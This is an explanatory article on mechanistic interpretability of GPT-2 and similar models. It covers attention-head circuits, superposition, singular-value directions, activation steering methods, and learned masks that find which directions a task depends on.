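# Steering language models through functional directions instead of whole components

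## Components, directions and the proposal to study directions

A functional direction is a single axis in a language model's weights or activations that has one identifiable function, such as making "she" more likely and "he" less likely as the next word. Interpretability research, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, has mostly focused on a model's components, which are its built-in parts. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) proposes studying directions instead, because a component can do several jobs and can share a job with other components.

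### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the list has 768 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every component reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have added, and it does no processing of its own.

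Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and researchers name a head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer. A head's query-key (QK) matrix determines how much weight the head gives each position. For the current position i and each position j up to and including i, the head computes a score xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ from the two residual vectors, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The output-value (OV) matrix determines what information the head moves. The head multiplies the residual vector at each position j by W_OV, takes the weighted sum and adds it to the residual stream at position i. In GPT-2 small, W_OV is a 768 by 768 matrix, but the head reduces each vector to 64 numbers before producing its output, so it can write along at most 64 independent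 directions.

The other kind of component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works at each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies by another matrix before adding the result to the stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) sketches a division of labour in which attention mainly carries information between tokens, while much of the more abstract processing happens in the MLP layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

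Because components only add to the residual stream, its 768 coordinates have no special status. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly the same. Coordinate 300 is therefore no more likely to be meaningful than any other axis, and if the stream does hold something meaningful along an axis, researchers have to find that axis.

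### Finding circuits by switching off heads

Component-level research looks for circuits. A circuit is the set of interacting parts that carries out a given task in a model, and the best-known one comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Their task was indirect object identification: given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure solves it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output the other. As their measure they took the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 such sentences GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on this difference, and it prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. (The task remains a standard test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small a lower score of 79.7%, presumably because it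 counts an answer as right only when the model actually outputs the correct name, which is harder than ranking it above one rival.)

Such a search relies mostly on two interventions, ablation and patching. Ablation replaces a component's output with a fixed value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zero, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. They instead used each head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the information that determines the answer. Patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. Wang and colleagues refined this into path patching, which makes the replacement only along the direct routes from one head to a chosen target. This separates a head's own effect from effects that pass through other heads.

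Working backwards from the logits, Wang and colleagues found three heads that raise the correct name most directly (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which they called name mover heads. At the final position, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary", and they copy the tokens they attend to. When the researchers passed name tokens through each head's OV matrix, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Using patching, they then found four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) that steer the name movers' attention away from "John". They called these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. The S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition of "John". The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and it keeps 87% of the logit difference when all other heads are ablated.

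The same experiments that produced this good result also show where whole-head ablation goes wrong. Knocking out all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of this work compensated. The team also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets where the gap reached 87% of the original logit difference. Removing a head measures how the rest of the network behaves without it, which can be quite different from what the head contributes when the network is intact.

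### One head with several jobs, one job across several heads

Another problem arises when a head has more than one function. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to examine all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For each head, they inspected the ten directions most attributable to it. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks.

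The estimate depends on people judging by eye whether ten patterns belong together, so the exact figure is approximate. For head 10.2, however, the researchers also checked without the autoencoder. This head helps to copy digits seen earlier in a text ("Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8") and to complete the random-looking strings at the end of picture links. Ablating it harmed performance on both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer. Someone who ablated it to stop the model copying digits would therefore break the links too. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes more generally that ablation can show that a head matters without showing which function it serves.

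Evidence also suggests that one job can be spread across several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained substitute attention layers to reproduce the output of the original layers, using thousands of heads that each write along a single direction. About 25% of the learned units drew on more than one original head. One unit, which predicts "you" when a phrase containing it repeats, is split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M, a small open model. These units come from a trained imitation, and another training method might divide the work differently. Some well-known functions, such as continuing a repeated sequence, also sit mostly within single heads, which is evidence against the strongest version of the proposal.

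The indirect object circuit shows what studying a finer unit can add. Wang and colleagues knew that the S-inhibition heads pass on a signal about the position of the first "John", but could not tell what kind of position it was. Kissane and colleagues found three directions in the attention output of layer 5 whose response to a repeated name depends on whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and". To test whether this was the signal, they took activations from prompts with different names and with filler text that shifted every position, but with the same order around "and". Patching these activations into the two layers that carry the signal preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where blanking those layers' outputs scores zero. Patching from prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

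Components still have one large practical advantage over directions, which is that the architecture specifies what they are. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that the compute needed to test parts by patching or ablation grows in proportion to their number. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, but those heads have up to 9,216 directions in their OV matrices alone, and the architecture doesn't show which of those directions are meaningful.

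### Features as directions, and superposition

A direction is a unit vector r, and the amount of it in an activation h is the projection h·r, the sum of the products of matching entries. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store information as directions. In the version presented in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature of the input has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The architecture of these models is also a reason to expect linear representations, because a matrix multiplication can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step, whereas a feature stored in a curved arrangement would need several.

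A space of 768 dimensions has only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network can use these overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network stored the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

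Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on the other two. The network can filter out these false readings as long as few features are active together. For example, a non-linear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the −0.81s. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the condition for overlap in a similar toy model, where the represented features can all stay perpendicular until they outnumber the dimensions, and then have to overlap. This complicates changing a model, since a push along one direction also shifts the readings on every direction that overlaps with it.

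In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form is false. For example, language models place the days of the week and the months of the year around a circle, which no single axis can capture. The weak form is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses.

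Lee and colleagues suggest asking the question only for a specific model, layer, feature and set of inputs. An example from their survey shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from activations, on a network that had learnt the board game Othello. The probes were 62–75% accurate at predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% when predicting whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent.

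They also insist on distinguishing information that is present in an activation from information that the rest of the model uses. A probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, someone has to change the activation along the direction and see whether the output changes to match. This distinction matters for all work on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs.

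### Directions from weights

Researchers get directions from two places. One is the weights, which stay fixed after training and which anyone with a copy of the model can analyse without running a single prompt. The usual tool is singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece, called a singular direction of the original matrix, is a rank-one matrix. It measures how much of the input lies along an input direction v, multiplies that by the strength σ (the singular value), and writes the result along an output direction u. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's.

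For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), so it stretches vectors along (1, 1)/√2 by a factor of 3. It sends (1, −1) to itself, so its strength along (1, −1)/√2 is 1. The input and output directions coincide here because W is symmetric, but in a real model they generally differ. W is the sum of a piece with strength 3, whose four entries are all 1.5, and a piece with strength 1, whose rows are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). When the input is (1, 0), the stronger piece contributes (1.5, 1.5) and the weaker piece contributes (0.5, −0.5), so the output is (2, 1). Deleting the weaker piece leaves only the stronger piece's contribution, (1.5, 1.5).

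If W were the OV matrix of a head with two jobs, and each job used its own singular direction, one could switch off either job separately. Whether real heads are organized this way is an empirical question. The pieces of the decomposition are perpendicular by definition, while features in superposition overlap, so a singular direction may mix several functions. A large singular value also does not imply importance for a given task, since a strong piece has no effect on prompts whose activations have no component along its input direction.

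### Directions from activations

The other source of directions is the activations that a model produces on chosen prompts. The standard method is the difference in means. The researcher collects one set of prompts that show a behaviour or concept and another set that do not, records the activations at some layer and token position, and subtracts the average for the second set from the average for the first. If the two averages are (1.6, 2.8) for the first set and (1, 2) for the second, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes variants that range from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to averages over many pairs.

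Every layer and token position yields its own candidate direction, so researchers have to choose among them. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists the common ways to do this: try the candidates and keep the one with the strongest or clearest effect, or rank them by some statistic. A weakness of the method is that any difference between the two sets of prompts affects the direction. If the prompts that show the behaviour are also longer or more formal, the direction will partly encode length or formality.

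Singular directions come from the weights, so they avoid this dependence on prompts, but researchers must work out what each one means by finding which inputs activate it and which tokens it promotes. A difference in means has a known meaning from the start if the prompts were well chosen. The two kinds of direction can still be compared directly, because the output vector u of a head's singular direction is also a direction in the residual stream.

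### Adding, ablating and capping

Steering with a known direction r takes a few lines of arithmetic. If the activation is h = (2, 1) and the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of h onto r is h·r = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

| Intervention | Formula | New activation | New projection on r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, with α = 3 | h + αr | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| Directional ablation | h − (h·r)r | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
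| Capping from above, at τ = 1 | h − max(0, h·r − τ)r | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| Capping from below, at τ = 3 | h + max(0, τ − h·r)r | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 |
| Clamping, to c = 4 | h − (h·r)r + cr | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 |

In every row, the part of h perpendicular to r, (0.8, −0.6), is unchanged. The methods differ in how they affect other activations. Adding the steering vector αr shifts every activation by the same amount, whether or not the behaviour was already present. Directional ablation, for which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives the formula in the table, removes all of r from each activation, so the size of the change varies. Clamping, in the formula of *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), sets the reading to the same value for every activation.

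Capping is the gentlest of these, because it leaves alone any activation already on the right side of the threshold. With a ceiling of 1, for example, an activation with a projection of 0.5 stays unchanged. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default character of chat models, uses a floor instead and sets it from the range of projections that the model normally shows. Such a threshold depends on the data used to calibrate it, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages.

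Some edits to activations are equivalent to edits to weights. A layer that computes Wh + b, where b is a fixed vector called the bias, computes Wh + b + αr after steering, so adding a vector amounts to changing the bias, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) observes. Rescaling a singular direction is different because its effect depends on the input. Doubling the weaker piece of the example matrix changes the output for (1, 0) from (2, 1) to (2.5, 0.5), but the output for (1, 1) stays at (3, 3) because that input has nothing along (1, −1).

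## Signals between attention heads: list recall in GPT-2

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) gave an early demonstration that singular directions can have identifiable functions. They studied how attention heads in GPT-2 small pass information to heads in later layers. A head adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream, and a later head could in principle respond to any part of that vector. But for two connections in the indirect object circuit, they found that the information occupies only one or two dimensions. They used these dimensions to edit the model and to explain why it has trouble recalling items from long lists.

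### Measuring the connection between two heads

Elhage and colleagues named three ways an earlier head can affect a later one in 2021. In query composition, the vector that the earlier head adds at a position changes where the later head attends from that position. In key composition, it changes how much attention the position receives. In value composition, it changes what the later head copies from the position.

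Elhage and colleagues also proposed a composition score, which estimates the strength of such a connection from the weights alone:

CS = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix. W₂ is the later head's QK matrix for query composition (transposed for key composition), or its OV matrix for value composition. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula treats vectors as rows, so the earlier matrix comes first. If the earlier head writes nothing along the directions that the later head reads, the product and the score are both zero.

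For whole heads, the score was mostly noise. Wang and colleagues' experiments had already shown which heads in the circuit affect which, but Merullo and colleagues found that these pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. A rough calculation shows why. Each head writes along 64 directions and reads along 64, out of 768, and two unrelated sets of that size overlap a fair amount by chance. If all the singular values are equal, two unrelated heads score about 0.036. If one direction written by the earlier head coincides exactly with one that the later head reads, the score rises only to about 0.039. Scoring only the rank-one piece that writes along the shared direction gives 0.125, compared with about 0.036 for an unrelated piece.

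Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split each earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 rank-one pieces and scored each piece separately. They number the pieces from zero in order of strength, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest piece of head 8.6. Head 8.6 is one of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The score of 8.6.2 with mover head 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for the pieces of head 8.6. Each of the other inhibition heads also has one piece that dominates its connection with 9.9. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, affects the inhibition heads mainly through two pieces, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. Merullo and colleagues call these low-dimensional connections communication channels, and they call the one from the inhibition heads to the mover head the inhibition channel.

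The cleaned-up score can also help find connections. Starting from piece 7.9.6 and looking only at weights, Merullo and colleagues recovered a large part of the known circuit. They also found that piece 8.3.0 has the strongest connection with head 9.9 of any piece in the model, although earlier work had not linked head 8.3 to copying. In sentences that mention an object and later a verb, head 8.3 put about 35% of its attention on the object when the object suited the verb (such as a book and "reading") and about 5% when it did not. But adding a multiple of 8.3.0's output direction to the residual stream raised 9.9's attention to the relevant tokens only from 9% to 12% on average, and the result varied a lot between examples. A high composition score is a good reason to investigate a piece, but editing the piece may not have much effect.

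### Removing and scaling single pieces

The edits worked better for the inhibition channel. Merullo and colleagues removed one piece at a time by setting its singular value to zero, and measured the effect with the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score ranges from 1, when all the attention goes to the correct name, to −1, when it all goes to the wrong one. Removing the piece with the highest composition score generally reduced the inhibition score by 7–14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect.

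Those reductions are modest, but each edit changed only one piece of one head and left the other inhibition heads intact. The opposite experiment better shows how much the channel matters. When the researchers kept only the channel piece in each inhibition head and deleted the other 63, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only the piece with the largest singular value, the score fell to 0.04, so a piece's singular value was a poor guide to its importance here.

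To find out what the channel represents, Merullo and colleagues edited activations on 200 prompts, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. They replaced the output of head 8.10 with varying multiples of the output direction of piece 8.10.1. Lowering the multiple made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and raising it made 9.9 avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. Replacing the output also removes the effect of head 8.10's own attention, so the head could not have passed on anything about the names in the prompt. The direction therefore encodes a position, first or second, which fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that the signal depends on the order of the names around "and". Random heads and pieces outside the channel did not have this effect.

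A similar edit one step earlier in the circuit also controls which name 9.9 avoids. It adds a vector from the plane of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 at one of the two names, just before the inhibition heads.

The results so far concern attention, which can change without changing the model's answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had also warned of a "subspace illusion", in which an edit along a direction changes the output through a route the model does not normally use. To address both concerns, Merullo and colleagues patched the inhibition channel between prompts that differed as little as possible. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names but switched the answer in only 35% of cases, so the patch usually cancelled the model's preference without reversing it. Makelov and colleagues had reported corresponding figures of −8% and 0% for a baseline direction, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction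 optimized for this purpose. The channel's results come fairly close to those of the optimized direction, even though Merullo and colleagues took its directions straight from the weights.

### Recalling an item from a list

The indirect object task has only two candidate names. On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where repetition would be wrong, such as after a comma in a series. This suggested that the same channel might select among more than two items, so Merullo and colleagues designed the Laundry List task to test it. Each prompt's first sentence lists N objects to buy, and the second gives the order of purchase but stops before the last object. If the list is a pencil, a cup and a leash, and the second sentence mentions the cup and then the pencil, the model should answer "leash". The order changes between the sentences, so the model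 can't solve the task by continuing a pattern. The researchers made 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20.

GPT-2 small gets 64% right with three objects and does worse as the list grows. It is also strongly biased towards the last item, whether or not that item is missing. The architecture doesn't cause either problem, since attention can retrieve a token from any earlier position equally well. On these prompts, the inhibition heads attend strongly to the objects that the second sentence repeats, as they do to the repeated name in the original task.

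Scaling a single piece was no longer enough to control the mover head. The head would attend to the first item or the last, and the items in between all fell at one point on the line. Merullo and colleagues therefore combined the channel pieces of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, leaving out 7.3 because it had mattered least. The three output directions give a three-dimensional space, which they searched by brute force. They set each piece to values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 and ran the prompts at all 9,261 combinations to see which item head 9.9 attended to most. This took about 12 hours on one graphics card for each list length.

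In the resulting map, the first and last items have their own regions, and each additional item takes up a wedge between them. Moving through the space therefore moves the mover head's attention along the list, much as changing an index selects a different entry in an array. At around nine or ten items, the wedges become thin and begin to break up. Merullo and colleagues argue that this crowding partly explains why the model fails on long lists.

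They then ran the model with the three pieces set to the region for the position of the correct answer. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unedited model's accuracy with four. In general, the edited model handled a list about as well as the unedited model handled one half as long. The gains were often more than 20 percentage points, but they shrank as the list grew.

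The edit is useful mainly as evidence about the cause of the failures, because nobody could use it as a repair without already knowing where the answer is. Even when the edit supplies the position of the missing item, the model gets about half of the eight-object lists wrong, so working out which item is missing can't be the whole difficulty. Much of the trouble must come from directing attention to the right place or from copying what is there, and crowding would explain that. But the case for crowding rests mainly on the wedges breaking up at about the lengths where accuracy is poor, and longer lists could be harder for other reasons. Merullo and colleagues measured the edit only on this task, so its effect on other text is unknown.

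### Where the method stops

The models are very small by current standards. The team found a similar channel in Pythia-160M, where one inhibition head (6.6) affects a mover head (9.5) mainly through a single piece. Larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also lose accuracy as the laundry list grows, though more slowly. The largest Pythia model tested does well on lists of up to about ten objects. It is unknown whether these larger models use the same mechanism.

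The method also relied on a circuit that other researchers had already worked out, so Merullo and colleagues knew which heads to compare. They chose the relevant pieces by hand. They found no comparable channel for key composition. When they examined the connection from head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, to head 5.5, an induction head that continues repeated sequences, no single piece of head 4.11 stood out. Finally, many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their position. Such a model has no single QK matrix to put into the formula, so the query and key scores are not available.

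### Tracing signals on individual prompts

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, developed a related method independently, and it avoids some of these problems. They criticize the composition score for being static, since it depends only on the weights, whereas the singular directions that matter change with the prompt. Their method starts from the attention score that a head actually computes for a pair of tokens. Splitting the QK matrix into its singular directions splits the score as well:

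xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ = σ₁(xᵢ·u₁)(v₁·xⱼ) + σ₂(xᵢ·u₂)(v₂·xⱼ) + …

A term is large only if the token at position i has a large component along u and the token at position j has one along the matching v. Of the 64 terms in GPT-2 small, Franco and Crovella treat the largest group that sums to zero or less as noise. Usually no more than 20 terms remain, and often just two or three.

The number of directions a head uses depends on its function. On 256 indirect object prompts, head 8.6 consistently used about six directions to determine where to attend, while head 4.11 mostly used one. Head 3.0 used many, which makes sense because it has to check whether two tokens are identical in every respect. Low-dimensional signals are common in this model, but some functions need most of a head's capacity.

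Franco and Crovella then traced each signal back to the earlier heads that wrote it, and tested these connections by removing or doubling the signal. The edits were tiny, and the edited residual vector generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original. But removing a signal still lowered performance for almost all the connections they tested, and doubling it raised performance.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, turned this approach into a precise search problem. Given a head that attends to a certain token, they look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components had written nothing in that subspace. The softmax function makes this hard, because the attention a token receives depends on the scores of all the other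 tokens. They therefore replace the attention weight with "relative attention", which is the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens, as they explain in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a short presentation of the work. If three tokens have scores of 5, 2 and 1, the relative attention on the first is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

Relative attention is a sum, so it can be divided exactly among singular directions and earlier components. If a token gets more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive. An edit that reduces its relative attention to zero must therefore reduce the token's attention to an equal share or less. In this sense, the method proves that a signal caused the attention.

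The method traces a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model, without patching or comparison prompts. Its circuits match known ones about as well as those from earlier methods, and changing the signals changes the model's performance. The method also unexpectedly found "control signals" behind attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first in the text) that heads attend to when there is no useful information to move. Some of the singular directions involved are nearly identical across many heads, so this is another function that does not belong to a single component.

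These traces included many parts that did not matter. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, attribute this to two shortcuts in the 2025 method, which searched for the subspace and the components separately and used relative attention instead of the actual softmax. Their revised method considers every pairing of an earlier component with a singular direction and removes the most influential pairings until the actual attention weight falls below a threshold. It also handles rotary encoding by applying the rotation to the token vectors first, so that each head keeps a single QK matrix.

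| Model, on the indirect object task | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, 2026 method | Links, 2025 method | Links, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most of the remaining signals use just one singular direction. The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, which leaves gaps in the circuits.

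The finer traces also show that head 9.9 receives different signals depending on which name is correct. When it is the second of the two, four heads mark it with a signal that a language model, asked to describe the signals, labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the matching signal at the final position, and head 9.9 attends to the name because the two match. When the correct name comes first, the signal that 9.9 receives at the final position has a negative cosine similarity to the one in the other case, and the descriptions refer only to more general sentence structure. A component-level circuit diagram would show the same head with the same function in both cases. The labels need some caution, because 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed the researchers' own statistical test, but only 31% did in Gemma-2 2B.

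All of these methods assume that singular directions line up with meaningful features, but superposition gives a reason to doubt that. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied why they might still line up, using a toy model that stores 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features settled into ten pairs pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then added a head and trained it to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the first token and another in the second. The head's QK matrix then had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. Training had also made those two features perpendicular to all the others, so they no longer overlapped with them.

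The true features in a real model are unknown, so the researchers tested whether a few singular directions account for most of a head's attention, as they should if the idea is right. In Pythia-160M, one to four were typically enough for the heads in the indirect object circuit, and the number fell during training. The pattern disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values alone don't explain it. Alignment was imperfect when the toy head had to respond to more features than it had dimensions. Most singular directions still matched a feature, but some of the less important features shared a direction.

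## Directions inside attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2

Merullo and colleagues chose their singular directions by hand, in heads that earlier work had already placed in a circuit. Ahmad and colleagues automated the choice and applied it to the whole model. They split every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small into singular directions, about 37,000 in total. For each direction, they trained a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how much a given task depends on it. On three tasks, they could switch off more than 90% of the directions and still reproduce much of the model's behaviour, though how much they reproduced varied a lot between tasks.

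### Folding the biases into the matrices

Singular value decomposition works on matrices, but GPT-2's layers also add biases. An attention head computes its query and key by multiplying the residual vector by a separate matrix for each and adding a bias. Leaving out the biases would mean analysing a slightly different model. Ahmad and colleagues therefore append a constant 1 to every input vector, which turns the bias into one more row of the matrix. Franco and Crovella did the same for QK matrices in 2024.

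Suppose a head's vectors each contain one number, with query 2x + 1 and key 3y − 1, where x comes from the current token and y from the token that might receive attention. The attention score is their product, 6xy − 2x + 3y − 1. Placing the matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 6) between the vectors (1, x) and (1, y) gives the same score. The term 3y depends only on the token that might receive attention, so biases allow a head to favour certain tokens regardless of the current one.

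The same step gives four kinds of augmented matrix in GPT-2 small:

| Matrix | Function | Size | Non-zero singular directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK, one per head | Sets attention scores | 769 × 769 | 64 |
| OV, one per head | Sets what the head writes | 769 × 768 | 65 |
| MLP input, one per layer | Feeds the neurons | 769 × 3,072 | up to 769 |
| MLP output, one per layer | Writes the result to the stream | 3,073 × 768 | up to 768 |

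Each attention layer has one output bias shared by its 12 heads. Ahmad and colleagues assign a twelfth of this bias to each head, which adds a 65th direction to the head's OV matrix because the bias need not lie within the 64 directions that the head can otherwise write. The 144 heads and 12 MLP layers have 37,020 directions in total.

### Learning which directions a task needs

Each direction gets a mask, a number m between 0 and 1 that scales its contribution. The model's own weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the masks. Simply shrinking a direction towards zero would cause the problem that Wang and colleagues had with zero ablation, since later layers expect some input there. So the masked-out share of an OV or MLP direction carries activations from a corrupted prompt instead, one with a small change that alters the correct answer. If v is the input direction, u the output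 direction, σ the strength, x the normal activation and x′ the corrupted one, the direction writes:

σ [m(x·v) + (1 − m)(x′·v)] u

Suppose the projection on v is 4 for the normal prompt and −1 for the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 passes on 4, a mask of 0 passes on −1, and a mask of 0.8 passes on 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3. A mask of 0 is therefore ordinary patching applied to one direction instead of the whole component.

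Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

KL(p ‖ p_M) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + …)

The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities p_M are from the original model's probabilities p, and is zero when the two are identical. The second is an L1 penalty on every direction that stays on. Ahmad and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 0.00015, so keeping a direction fully on is worthwhile only if it lowers the divergence by at least that much. Because the target is the original model's output rather than the right answer, good masks should also preserve the model's mistakes.

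Unlike with the other matrices, Ahmad and colleagues leave out the corrupted activations for QK matrices, so a QK direction with a mask of 0 contributes nothing. Including them would add attention scores computed from the corrupted prompt to those from the original prompt. The corrupted prompt usually has the same sentence structure, so its scores may be close to the real ones. Replacing the real scores with the corrupted ones would then change very little, and the penalty would push the mask to zero even for a useful direction.

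As a result, the masks don't all measure the same thing. A low OV or MLP mask implies that the *difference* between the two prompts along that direction is unnecessary for the task, whereas a low QK mask implies that the direction itself is unnecessary for the head. The QK masks also reintroduce zero ablation, although removing one of 64 terms from a score is a much smaller disturbance than removing a whole head.

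### How closely the masked model matches the original

The first of the three tasks is indirect object identification, with 1,000 prompts for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The second, Greater-Than, uses prompts such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", which the model should complete with a number above 14. It has 2,000 training, 500 validation and 2,000 test prompts. In the third, the model should complete prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with a pronoun. This task has 1,000 training, 155 validation and 307 test prompts.

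| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, masked model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.79 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.77 ± 0.06 |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 ± 0.03 | not reported | not reported | 0.33 ± 0.06 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.07 |

A direction counts as kept if its mask is above 0.01. These percentages correspond to roughly 3,200, 1,800 and 1,200 directions. Ahmad and colleagues also give a second set of figures, in which more than 98% of directions are off for every task, but these include the hundreds of directions per head that have no effect because their singular value is zero. Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the two models rank the same token first.

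Ahmad and colleagues conclude that over 95% of the directions can be removed in the Greater-Than and pronoun tasks with minimal impact on performance. The pronoun results support this, since accuracy hardly changes and the masked model usually agrees with the original. The masked model is less faithful on the indirect object task. Accuracy falls by nine points, and a KL divergence of 0.21 means that the masked model typically gives the original's prediction about 81% of the probability the original gave it.

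On Greater-Than, the original and masked models agree on only a third of the prompts, which probably exaggerates the damage. After "1314", every ending from 15 to 99 is correct, and if the original model spreads its probability over many of them, a small shift can change which one is most likely. But without an accuracy figure, it is unclear whether the masked model still picks a later year. The claim of faithful reconstruction is therefore well supported for one task, roughly true for another and unproven for the third.

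In the OV and MLP matrices, the directions with low masks still carry the corrupted prompt's activations, which supply everything the two prompts have in common, such as the grammar and the topic. The kept directions have to supply only what distinguishes one prompt from the other, so even the good results don't mean that 3% of the directions could do the task alone. The results are still useful for finding where the model computes whether to output "he" or "she".

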